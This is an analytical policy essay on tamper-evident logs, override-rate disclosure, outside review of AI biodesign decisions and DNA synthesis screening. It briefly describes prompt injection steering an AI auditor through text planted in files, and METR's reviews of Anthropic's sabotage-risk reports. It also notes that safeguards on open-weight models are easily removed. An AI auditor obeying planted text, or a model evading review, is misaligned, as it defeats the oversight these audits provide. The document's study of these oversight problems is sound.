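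*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses an AI auditor instead of a person to examine private files inside protected hardware. The owner first signs a list of the files' hashes, so the auditor can tell if the owner swaps a file. Both sides then keep a hash chain of every question and answer. But the owner runs the search function, so a search could leave out an awkward file unless the auditor also goes through the full list. Text planted in a file might also steer the auditor, as it steered the language models in BioFirewall's tests.

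For now, a service could reasonably produce a proof covering every case each quarter and let human reviewers read a random sample in a secure room.

### Publishing override rates

Most people will never enter that room, so statistics will be the only evidence they see. If a regulator published each supplier's override rate, customers and journalists could ask why one supplier released 95% of its flagged orders and why the regulator had allowed it. But a person planning an attack could use the same rates to look for the supplier most likely to fill a dangerous order.

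Staff at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, argue against such disclosures in IFP's guide to securing the DNA supply chain, which they wrote. They call for "strategic ambiguity", enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. They compare screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. They write that car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did.

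Simple arithmetic supports keeping secret which suppliers screen their orders. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and catch 90% of bad orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught on the first order. If the attacker has a reliable list of the suppliers that don't screen, the chance is zero. Sentinel Bio's model also allows for deterrence, arrests and repeated attempts. It shows almost no benefit from raising screening coverage from 10% to 20%, but rapid improvement above 50 to 60%. Three studies that tested suppliers with simulated bad orders, which the guide's writers worked on or reviewed, remain unpublished, partly to preserve this uncertainty.

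The LoJack comparison is weaker than it looks, because a thief cannot tell whether a car has a transmitter, but a customer knows whether a supplier asked any questions. LoJack also worked when fewer than 2% of cars had it, whereas Sentinel Bio's model suggests that screening would achieve almost nothing at such low coverage. Ambiguity about which suppliers screen protects careless suppliers from their customers as well as from attackers.

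The US government has already given up some of that ambiguity. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which produced *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, published a list of suppliers that said they followed the earlier framework. Researchers who must buy from approved suppliers need to know which suppliers are approved. The day after the policy came out, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, welcomed it as a big step and restated strategic ambiguity as a goal for 2030, but did not discuss the list. The list and that goal are partly compatible, because a supplier that isn't on the list may still screen its orders.

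Override rates reveal different information from a list, and they are easy to misread because they depend on what each service counts as an override. An attacker might therefore learn less from a bare rate than Sentinel Bio's argument suggests, but the public would learn less too. Both would learn more from a breakdown by supplier, reason and time of day, which is the version to keep from general release.

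Aggregated figures can give the public some of what it needs at less risk. The regulator sees every supplier's numbers at once and publishes only the total. The public doesn't have to take the total on trust, because with some kinds of commitment, anyone can add the sealed values together. In the toy version, three suppliers seal their yearly overrides:

| Supplier | Overrides (secret) | Random number (secret) | Commitment (public) |
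|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 5 | 47 |
| Second | 30 | 9 | 93 |
| Third | 21 | 20 | 64 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 204, remainder 10 |

The regulator publishes the totals 63 and 34. Anyone can work out that seven times 34, plus 63, is 301, which also leaves a remainder of 10. Real schemes do the same with much larger numbers and, unlike this toy example, prevent a supplier from changing its figure later. The regulator still has to check each figure against that supplier's log, because a supplier can seal a false number. Three suppliers are too few, because any two could subtract their combined figures from the total to find the third's.

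A supplier could also prove to the regulator that its override rate is below some limit. *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026) describes a similar proof for banks that lets an auditor check the ratios between assets without seeing the balances. Publishing the results by name would bring back the original problem, because it would reveal which suppliers had failed.

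Each supplier can make its individual figure public after two years by opening its commitment, and anyone can then confirm that the number is the one it sealed at the time. An old figure is still useful to an attacker if the supplier has not changed its practices, so the regulator should first confirm that the supplier has fixed any serious weakness. There also has to be a final date after which the figure is published even if the weakness remains, or the suppliers that never improve would keep their figures secret the longest.

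## Outside review: who examines the decisions, and how

The work that people tend to call auditing requires three separate tasks, and a person who can do one often can't do the others. The tasks include comparing a supplier's sealed count of overrides with its log and assessing whether those overrides should have happened.

Case 413, the vaccine team's design, shows the difference. The log, as the service first kept it, records that the manager acted alone in releasing the design and gave "customer deadline" as the reason.

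Verifying the log means checking the signatures, the proofs that connect one checkpoint to the next, and whether each opened entry matches the root. Software does this in seconds. Whoever runs it needs the public keys, some old checkpoints and the entries being checked, but no knowledge of biology. Case 413 passes because nobody has altered anything.

To check procedure, the auditor compares the entries with the policy in force on the day of the decision. The auditor asks whether the manager had the authority to release the design, whether the required signatures exist, and whether the evidence supports the stated reason. Case 413 fails because the stated reason, a deadline, doesn't answer the objection that led to the refusal. Somebody trained in bank or pharmaceutical auditing could do most of these checks. They would need the text of the entries, a fixed code for each member of staff and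 every dated version of the policy, but seldom the design.

The decision has to be judged by a scientist who understands viral proteins and how people might misuse them. This reviewer needs the design, the screen's report and everything the service knew at the time. Case 413 would probably pass this review because the university's biosafety committee had approved the project, but the manager didn't know that and was lucky. If the operator asked only for a scientific opinion, it would be told that the release was fine, and the manager would have no reason to behave differently next time.

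A procedural auditor would pass a case in which two people signed a complete form with the evidence attached, even if both had misunderstood what the protein could do.

The scientist should read the entries up to the decision and write down a verdict before seeing what the service decided or how things turned out. Otherwise it is hard not to judge R-07 by facts that only emerged on the Thursday. Having two scientists review some of the cases also helps, because if they disagree on a fifth of them, one disagreement with R-07 doesn't mean much.

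Both kinds of reviewer need a standard for judging decisions, and much of this work has none. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, found that only the screening of DNA sequences was ready for outside assessment. Checks on customers, follow-up questions and reports to the police had no measurable standards, and suppliers seemed to disagree widely about which orders to report. Until such standards exist, a reviewer who calls a decision wrong may only mean that they would have decided differently.

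### Who appoints, pays, dismisses and silences

A reviewer's independence depends mostly on who holds four powers over them:

| Reviewer | Appointed by | Paid by | Can be dismissed by | Can be silenced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | The operator | The operator | The operator, by not renewing the contract | The operator, through a confidentiality clause |
| Government inspector | An agency | Taxpayers or fees | The agency | The agency, or secrecy law |
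| Industry body | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies together | Member companies together |
| University biosafety committee | The university | The university | The university | The university, within the limits of public-records rules |

A hired auditor can start quickly and may know the field well, but may be lenient because it wants its contract renewed. The certificate authority WoSign had an annual audit, but the audit report left out the unauthorised certificates WoSign had issued for GitHub.

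There is good experimental evidence that the conditions auditors work under affect the accuracy of their reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors.

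A biosecurity regulator could copy most of this. Operators would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign auditors at random for a fixed term, and a second team would reread some of the cases.

Unlike the other reviewers, a government inspector may have legal powers to demand documents and impose penalties. But the agency may have nobody who can interpret a protein design, and a department that funds research has an interest in finding its projects safe.

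Reviewers from companies in the same trade understand the work best. Many DNA suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which wrote a common screening protocol. Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the protocol useful but "largely an honor system", because the companies agreed on how to behave and then asked one another to comply. Members also have reason to be lenient with a rival that will review them next year.

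A biosafety committee's independence depends on whose decision it reviews. The committee at the vaccine team's university has no ties to the protein-design service, so it could reasonably review the service's handling of case 413. But it is a poor judge of whether the team should have had the design, because the same university employs the team and appoints the committee.

### From checkpoint to reply

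A review of the service's decisions from January to March could run like this:

1. On 1 April the service issues a checkpoint covering every entry up to the end of March, and the witnesses countersign it.
2. On 2 April the reviewer draws a random sample of cases.
3. The service opens those cases, and the reviewer's software checks each one against the checkpoint of 1 April.
4. The reviewer asks the university and the DNA supplier for their own records of the same cases and compares them.
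5. By 30 April the reviewer signs a finding for every case, and the service adds the findings to the log.
6. By 30 May the service answers each adverse finding. It either accepts the finding and states what it will change, or disputes it with reasons. If it doesn't answer, the finding goes to the regulator.

The checkpoint has to come before the draw. If the service knew on 31 March that the reviewer would ask for case 413, it could add a helpful entry that evening. After 1 April, anything it adds will appear under a later checkpoint.

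The reviewer shouldn't pick the cases by hand either, since a friendly reviewer could avoid the awkward ones. Both sides can agree in advance to use the winning numbers of a public lottery on 2 April as a seed. With N cases in the log, the i-th choice is then:

`case = 1 + (H(seed || i) mod N)`

"Mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N, and the software skips repeats. Anyone who has the seed can rerun the draw and confirm that the reviewer read the right cases.

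If the service can't open a case, the reviewer counts it as improper. A sample from the log can't include unlogged decisions, so the reviewer should also take a few dozen files from the university or orders from the supplier and look for them in the log.

Once the reviewer's findings are in the log, neither the service nor a reviewer who wants to please it can remove or soften a critical finding without the change being detected.

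### How many cases to read

Suppose a share p of a large set of decisions is improper. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula that gave the odds for planted test cases. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs:

| Share of decisions that are improper | Cases to read |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of cases needed is roughly three divided by p. It hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so 299 cases are enough for a log of 30,000 or three million.

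Small sets work differently. Take 200 overrides, two of them improper. That is also 1%, but each case the reviewer reads now noticeably shrinks the pile that's left. The chance of missing both is:

```
(200 − n) × (199 − n) / (200 × 199)

n = 59:    141 × 140 / 39,800 = 49.6%
n = 154:    46 × 45  / 39,800 =  5.2%
n = 155:    45 × 44  / 39,800 =  4.97%
```

If two of the 200 overrides are improper, the reviewer has to read 155 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is improper, the reviewer has to read 190 for the same chance, and may as well read all 200.

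The reviewer should usually read every override and sample the routine approvals, because a single random sample of the whole log could miss most of the overrides. At the busy service described earlier, a random sample of 299 of the 10,000 requests would include only about four of the 140 overrides.

A better plan for that service is to read all 200 flagged cases, including the 60 refusals, and 299 of the 9,800 others. If a flagged case takes 20 minutes and an ordinary one takes five, the review takes about 92 hours, a little over two working weeks for one person. Requests that passed under an exemption look like ordinary ones, so they need a separate sample, and the reviewer should also read every decision that granted an exemption. A general chatbot might have thousands of overrides a month, and its reviewer may have to read all of those in the most dangerous categories and a large share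 of the rest.

All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every improper decision they read. A reviewer who recognises only half would need to read 598 decisions instead of 299. Even if that reviewer read every override, they would have a one-in-four chance of missing both of two improper ones. A second, equally good reader working separately would cut that chance to about 6%.

If the reviewer finds no problems in a sample of 299 of the 9,800 routine approvals, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are improper, but 1% would be 98 approvals. If a manager slips one bad release in among the routine ones, the reviewer has about a 3% chance of drawing it. Checks that software can run on every entry, such as a search for releases without a second signature, should therefore cover the whole log.

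### Rules in California and Congress

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, though neither will have much effect for a while. They are the first such state standards in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) covers most of the four powers. The company under review may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor over conflicts of interest, poor documentation or cybersecurity lapses.

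The law also has a sensible rule for redacting the annual reports these auditors will send to the state. The auditor decides what to remove, must describe and justify each removal as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 813 doesn't require companies to hire auditors. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the new standards will count as relevant evidence but won't decide the case. That may be the main incentive to get one.

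The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), unregistered people may not sell or carry out covered audits from January 2029. Auditors must sign and date their reports, may not punish employees who blow the whistle, and may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. Earlier drafts also banned such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law does not include this ban.

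SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. California law does not seem to require a protein-design service to record its overrides, so a review of case 413 might not count as a covered audit.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), bill S. 3741, has not become law but would go further for DNA suppliers. As introduced on 29 January, it would require audits to ensure that suppliers have properly scrutinised orders and customers, and adversarial tests at random intervals, in which testers try to get a bad order through. A supplier that fails would get a grace period and could then lose its status. The Attorney General could also sue, with damages of up to $750,000 for a company. The bill covers sellers of DNA and of synthesis machines, but not AI design tools.

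The bill as introduced doesn't specify which records a supplier must keep or for how long, and it has no rule to protect them from alteration. This is a serious gap because the bill relies on audits. Mackelprang compares the ways of assessing a supplier and finds that only an audit can cover everything, including record-keeping and cybersecurity. But what an auditor learns depends entirely on how faithfully the supplier's policies and records reflect its actual practice. A supplier that expects an audit could alter its records beforehand, and the auditor would have no earlier checkpoint to compare them with.

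The bill's random tests would make up for some of this, because they show what a supplier does when it thinks a customer is real. They are awkward to run because the testers need invented customers, payment methods and delivery addresses, and a supplier that does its job properly may report them to the FBI. Mackelprang asks for assurances from the FBI to protect the people who take part. The tests also can't show why the supplier let an order through, or whether it treats other customers the same way. Audits and tests work best together, with the auditor checking the log against the tester's private list as well as other outside records.

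### What reviewers have found, and could not compel

There seems to be no published outside review of a biological AI service's individual approvals and overrides. The nearest examples come from university biosafety committees, government research funding and AI companies' reports on other risks.

Under NIH rules, a US biosafety committee must have at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post committee minutes online, though they may black out private or proprietary details. Before that, outsiders had to request them. In 2004 a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, requested minutes from nearly 400 committees and reported that many could not or would not supply useful ones. The group could publish its findings and complain to NIH, but it couldn't force a committee to meet or keep minutes.

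If the university had already posted the minutes, R-07 could have looked up the missing approval in case 413. An auditor could also use the minutes as a record that the service doesn't control.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is highly independent. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the agencies it examines neither appoint nor pay it. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the GAO examined how the US health department reviews proposals to fund research that could make pathogens more dangerous. It found that the department had no clear standard for which proposals the funding agencies should send for special review. It also found that the department didn't tell researchers, Congress or the public who took part in the reviews, what expertise they had or how they applied the criteria.

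The GAO recommended that the department share the parts that weren't sensitive. The GAO has a legal right to see agencies' records, but it can't order an agency to follow its recommendations.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has conducted the best-documented outside reviews of an AI company's internal records. Its reviews of Anthropic mainly concern sabotage by AI models and AI that speeds up AI research, but a reviewer of biological decisions would face the same problems with access and publication.

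For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied full and redacted versions of its draft, and METR then asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work against a developer that was trying to game the review. In May 2026, METR published its judgment that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low (METR, 2026).

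For the much deeper November 2026 assessment, METR staff spent about 11 weeks with internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

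METR had negotiated the right to publish its overall conclusions freely and to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, according to its own summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. It also added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR still concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

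Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have made the risks worse, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

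That is a fair argument, and it would be even stronger for a risk review that explains how to misuse a protein. But outsiders can't tell from the published report how much of the missing material was dangerous and how much was only inconvenient. A commitment would help a little. If a reviewer publishes a sealed value for the full report on the same day as the redacted version, a court or regulator that later obtains the full text can confirm that it hasn't changed since.

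Anthropic has since agreed to better terms for some reviewers. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access broadly like that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. The November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it.

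UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly dispute a removal, and that Anthropic compares the scheme to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. However, Anthropic invited METR, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. METR is the only reviewer at the highest of the scheme's three levels. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with biological expertise, is at the lowest level, where reviewers do narrow studies and have the weakest right to publish because they need Anthropic's permission.

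METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than a hired auditor, but it still has some. It lives on donations and takes no payment for its reviews. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it free access and usage credits. One investigation of a security incident at OpenAI used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A company that can stop supplying credits has some leverage over a reviewer who needs them.

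Attackers can target reviewers as well. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A reviewer with copies of a few hundred risk reviews on dangerous designs would be a more attractive target, which is another reason for reviewers to read them only in the operator's secure room.

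Some checks are internal. In a risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological safeguards had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts that traffic at 133 million chats. The report included a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The company asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and began by noting Claude's conflict of interest. Such a review may catch mistakes with little effort, but Anthropic chose the reviewer, ran the review and decided what to publish.

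Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report, but had not done so, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed the report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but not the one on biological and chemical weapons.

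## Whether verifiable logging would reduce biological risk

Logs, witnesses and outside reviewers cost money that could go to other protections. No one seems to have published measurements of whether tamper-evident records prevent biological harm, so the case for them still rests on argument. The most ambitious version tracks a design from tool to tool, beyond a single operator's log.

### One trail across many tools

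Berke and colleagues published that proposal through RAND in June 2026. Each tool would record a design's origin in a common structure and sign the record with a key that cannot leave the device. Hash chains would link the records, and an append-only log would let outsiders check them. For the vaccine team, such a system might work like this:

1. The protein-design service records its software version, the team's inputs and the time. Its hardware signs the record together with a hash of the design.
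2. A researcher edits the design in another program, which signs a new record containing the hashes of the old and new versions.
3. Each program posts a hash of its record to the shared log.
4. The team sends the DNA supplier the design and its history. The supplier checks the signatures, the links and the log before deciding whether to fill the order.

The proposal aims to let other scientists reproduce the work, prevent signers from later denying their signatures, make changes to the records detectable, and use a format that suits both current and future tools.

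Berke and colleagues think the serious obstacles are organizational and social rather than technical: nobody has the governance structure to run the shared infrastructure, an audit requirement would burden some researchers much more than others, and institutions have little capacity to review the records and act on them. They recommend settling governance first. They also recommend that groups of DNA suppliers run a pilot in which customers submit audit trails voluntarily, that regulators work out what the protocol would mean for the rules on dual-use research, and that tool developers look early for parts of the protocol that would be hard to build into their tools.

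A voluntary pilot will mostly attract honest customers. It can measure cost and inconvenience, but it won't show what an attacker would do.

### From a signed certificate to a draft standard

The idea goes back at least to *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, a 2024 NTI paper by Carter, Wheeler and colleagues based on interviews with more than 20 experts. The paper suggested that a design tool issue a signed certificate with each design, listing the input and output data, the algorithms the user ran, and the edits in order. A DNA supplier that didn't recognise a sequence could then use the certificate to get some idea of what the designer was trying to do. The paper proposed a pilot to test whether suppliers could interpret the certificate, whether users could hide their intent among many design specifications, and whether follow-up checks would take more or less time.

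NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025), written with the software company Lattice Automation, turned this into a draft standard. Metadata here means everything about a design except the sequence. It goes in a separate file, so a company can leave its proprietary sequence out. A hash links the file to the design, and a list of changes lets the supplier rebuild earlier versions.

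Even a difference in capitalization can break the link, because the same DNA sequence produces different hashes when written in capitals and in lower case. The standard therefore has to specify exactly what to hash. The draft also assumes that nobody has compromised the software that writes or reads the file. Its sample code encrypts the file with a shared key, which hides the contents but does not reliably expose changes. Signing with a private key, which the draft also describes, is better suited to detecting changes.

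The draft sets 11 tests for its proposal, including an attack by a red team (people who try to defeat the system) and a requirement that screening make no more mistakes than it does now. It reports no results. NTI's *Risky Business* states that the metadata saves time and reduces both false alarms and missed threats, but gives no measurements.

*Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, May 2026) presents metadata standards as one of three case studies. The case study describes a project the paper considers worth funding and does not report a trial. Its main addition is a reason for scientists to want the records apart from any biosecurity benefit. Researchers retrain and adjust biological AI tools so often that nobody can reproduce a result without knowing which version and inputs produced it. The paper suggests minimal records for low-risk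 tools, with user verification and a statement of intent for riskier ones.

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) lists screening metadata or audit logs before DNA synthesis as one of seven priority strategies, judged by projected feasibility and impact. The five publications in favour, including this one, are not five independent opinions. Carter worked on the 2024 paper, the draft standard and the case study. Berke took part in the 2024 project and co-wrote the priority list and the RAND proposal.

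### Five premises

Whether the log belongs to one operator or spans many tools, the argument that it would reduce biological risk needs all of these:

1. Consequential decisions pass through operators who keep logs.
2. Somebody could alter those logs or dispute what they contain.
3. The ability to detect a change would deter misconduct or speed up an investigation.
4. Someone competent will read the logs.
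5. The benefit exceeds the burden and the new risks.

Each premise is true of some operators and users and false of others, so the useful question is where all five hold at once.

### Designs made outside any log

The first premise fails for downloaded models, which run without an operator. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says that the open-weight models her team tested were about as capable as frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. A user can also remove a metadata recorder.

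The most worrying specialised tools are often open source. The assessment of 57 leading tools mentioned earlier put 13 in its highest category of concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Chan and colleagues report an open-source share that works out to eight of those 13. A logging rule for the highest category would therefore cover at most five tools that an operator fully controls.

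A missing signed history could become a useful warning sign, but only if most honest customers supply one. Suppose attackers never do. If 5% of honest customers supply a history, an attacker is only 1.05 times as likely as an honest customer to arrive without one. If 95% do, an attacker is 20 times as likely. Even at the 95% rate, if one customer in 100,000 is an attacker, about 5,000 honest customers would also have no history. A supplier could reasonably ask all of these customers more questions, but it couldn't refuse them all.

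Another reply is to keep the log where the DNA is made. The biochemists David Baker and George Church proposed this in *Science* in 2024, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024). Suppliers would screen and log every sequence they manufactured, and investigators could decrypt the records if a novel threat appeared. The log would cover designs from downloaded tools as well as hosted services.

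*Synthesis Tamper-evident Attestation and Molecular Provenance (STAMP)* proposes that synthesisers with a secure chip add a 120-letter barcode to all the DNA they make, to show that it came from a registered machine that nobody had tampered with. Unregistered machines wouldn't add a barcode. In 2024, the best enzymatic benchtop machine could reliably make strands no longer than the barcode, which would have left no room for any other sequence.

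### No known forgery

Berke and colleagues call existing documentation "mutable", but their summary of the proposal cites no case of anyone falsifying a biosecurity log. NTI's two papers on metadata describe only how tampering might happen.

The lack of a known case of log falsification is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders have little chance of noticing when an ordinary log has been falsified. If they had a 2% chance of discovering each falsified log, there would be a 55% chance that they had discovered none out of 30.

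In two cases from other fields, the records were wrong or incomplete from the start, so tamper evidence wouldn't have helped. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported false readings, and WoSign's audit left out the unauthorised certificates. If biosecurity is similar, gating and comparison with outside records would catch more misconduct than hash chains would.

Still, a log can be useful when nobody has falsified anything. If the university claimed in June that the service had invented the conditions on case 413 after the release, the service could disprove the claim with an outside checkpoint from March that covers those conditions. Without that checkpoint, even an honest service would have no independent evidence to support its account.

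Tampering is also a more serious concern for a design history than for an operator's own log. The history may reach the supplier through the customer, and a malicious customer has a strong motive to edit it. This risk justifies signing the history before any forgery has been found.

### Deterrence and intent

A signed log mainly deters people who appear in it under their own names and have something to lose. The manager in case 413 would probably hesitate to reword entry 6, but an attacker using a stolen identity has less reason to care about the record. Baker and Church wrote only that universal recording "may deter bad actors", as quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*.

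RAND (2026) draws a related distinction between types of attacker in announcing a strategy of nine layered safeguards. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, while the odds of getting caught may matter more to a well-funded group or a state. The safeguards include better attribution of attacks, real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs between organisations. Trustworthy logs could support all three, but the announcement doesn't list them as a separate safeguard.

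A customer can still sign a false statement of purpose. NTI replies that a supplier can compare the stated purpose with the history of the work. If the two don't match, the supplier can ask the customer about the specific discrepancy, even if the history is incomplete.

That comparison will produce false alarms because honest work is messy. In a realistic example from the draft standard, a postdoctoral researcher assembles a design from several sources and keeps changing it for 18 months. A graduate student then inherits it, renames everything, makes variants, and brings in a colleague to fix problems that came up during ordering. A simple rule that counts edits or editors would flag this laboratory, while a careful attacker might produce a much tidier file.

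The case that logging would speed up investigations seems stronger. Aveggio and colleagues expect metadata to help police trace harmful designs. But an investigator with a sequence from a patient can't simply look up its hash, because a single mutation changes the hash completely. The record-keepers would have to open their sealed records or search them for similar sequences. After that search, the log would be most useful for showing which records existed before the outbreak and for clearing people who had nothing to do with it.

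### The unread log and the careful reader

A service could keep a complete, accurate, tamper-evident log of its decisions that nobody ever reads. Another could use an ordinary database that any manager can edit, but have a careful scientist read every case.

Suppose each service makes 100 improper releases, and the scientist recognises 80% of those whose records are intact. At the second service, managers disguise some of the records before the scientist sees them.

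| Log | Reader | Records disguised | Improper releases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Editable | Careful scientist | 5 | 76 |
| Editable | Careful scientist | 60 | 32 |
| Perfect | Careful scientist | 0 | 80 |

An operator that can afford only one of tamper-evident logging and a scientist to review the logs should hire the scientist. Even when managers disguise most of the bad cases, the scientist finds 32 more than would be found with no reviewer. But the number of disguised records probably depends on the reviewer, because managers have no reason to alter a log until someone competent reads it. Tamper evidence therefore becomes more valuable as reviewing improves, and the rate of falsification in unread logs would understate its value.

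A log that nobody reads still has some value, because investigators can open it after an accident and staff may behave better while they think somebody might be reading it. The effect on staff will fade once they learn that nobody is. When Anthropic's biological safeguards failed to run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, a log of the active safeguards could have revealed the gap on the first day, but only if a person or program had checked it.

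Berke and colleagues describe the difficulty of finding people to read the logs as limited institutional capacity. The difficulty depends on the scope of the logging. The quarterly review of the busy service described earlier took about 92 hours. If all 13 tools of highest concern had a service of that size, their reviews would take 1,196 hours a quarter, which is full-time work for two to three people. Those people would need rare skills, but a government could pay for them. Reviewing logs from a general chatbot, or a design history for every DNA order if a rule required one, would take far more people.

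AI could do some of the work of verifying customers. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* compared language models with people at gathering information about whether a customer is legitimate. The models were much cheaper and faster, with comparable accuracy. The comparison covered gathering information, not deciding what to do with it, and the study suggests that future systems pass uncertain cases to people.

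Someone must also have the power to act on what the log shows. If a reviewer finds an improper release but cannot demand an answer, the finding is recorded accurately but has no further effect.

### The bill, and the comfort of a valid signature

A large AI company can add signing hardware and a compliance team without much trouble, but many biological AI tools come from university groups. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, argues that managed access alone would cost these groups too much. Carter and colleagues found that academic laboratories get little or no money to maintain finished projects. Some laboratories release a tool openly in part so that it stays available after the grant ends.

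A logging duty that applied only to hosted tools could therefore backfire. A laboratory that couldn't afford to comply might stop hosting its model and publish it for download instead, which would leave no operator to log its use.

Tiered requirements would remove much of the burden. The assessment of 57 tools put 13 in the top category, 15 in a middle category that needs case-by-case judgement, and 29 below that. If only the top 13 needed full records, most academic developers would have little to do. Funders could pay for a shared logging service for the rest, but there is nobody to govern it by deciding which tools may join, cancelling stolen keys and settling who may read which records. If the largest AI companies ran the service, small laboratories would depend on their competitors for permission to order DNA smoothly.

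A shared log also creates new risks. It would be an attractive target for thieves, and even sealed entries could reveal how often a company was working on something.

Verifiable logs could create false reassurance if a busy employee sees a valid signature and stops asking questions. Suppose a supplier's follow-up calls catch 60% of bad orders, and the supplier stops calling when an order comes with a valid signed history. To do as well as before, it would need the histories themselves to expose 60% of the bad orders that carry them. Nobody knows whether they would expose that many or far fewer. Until a pilot measures this, suppliers should keep all their existing checks when an order has a signed history.

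### Better logs or universal screening

The same money and political effort could go towards making every DNA supplier screen its orders. IFP calls synthetic DNA currently the most promising point to intervene, because an order shows what is being ordered and who is ordering it. Screening also works on designs made with downloaded tools.

Screening still has large gaps, even under the new federal policy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) counted more than 30 leading suppliers that had committed to screen voluntarily, and argued that a voluntary system penalises those that spend money on safety. Gammack adds that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

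The earlier example, in which 80% of suppliers screen and catch 90% of the bad orders they receive, gives an idea of the difference.

| Change | Bad orders caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Logs and histories so good that screening suppliers miss nothing | 80 |
| Ordinary screening at every supplier | 90 |

Even logs better than anyone could build would gain eight, while ordinary screening by every supplier would gain 18. Better logs also don't help stop an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen.

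The argument for logs gets stronger as coverage rises and sequence screening weakens. Chan and colleagues describe research in which AI tools produced variants of harmful proteins that existing screens did not reliably detect. Updated screens did much better, but further advances in these tools will require stronger screens. Baum and colleagues, who developed SecureDNA, expect screening to hold back widespread access to pandemic agents for many years, but to become gradually less effective as protein design improves. When a sequence resembles nothing on the hazard list, its history may be one of the few clues a supplier has.

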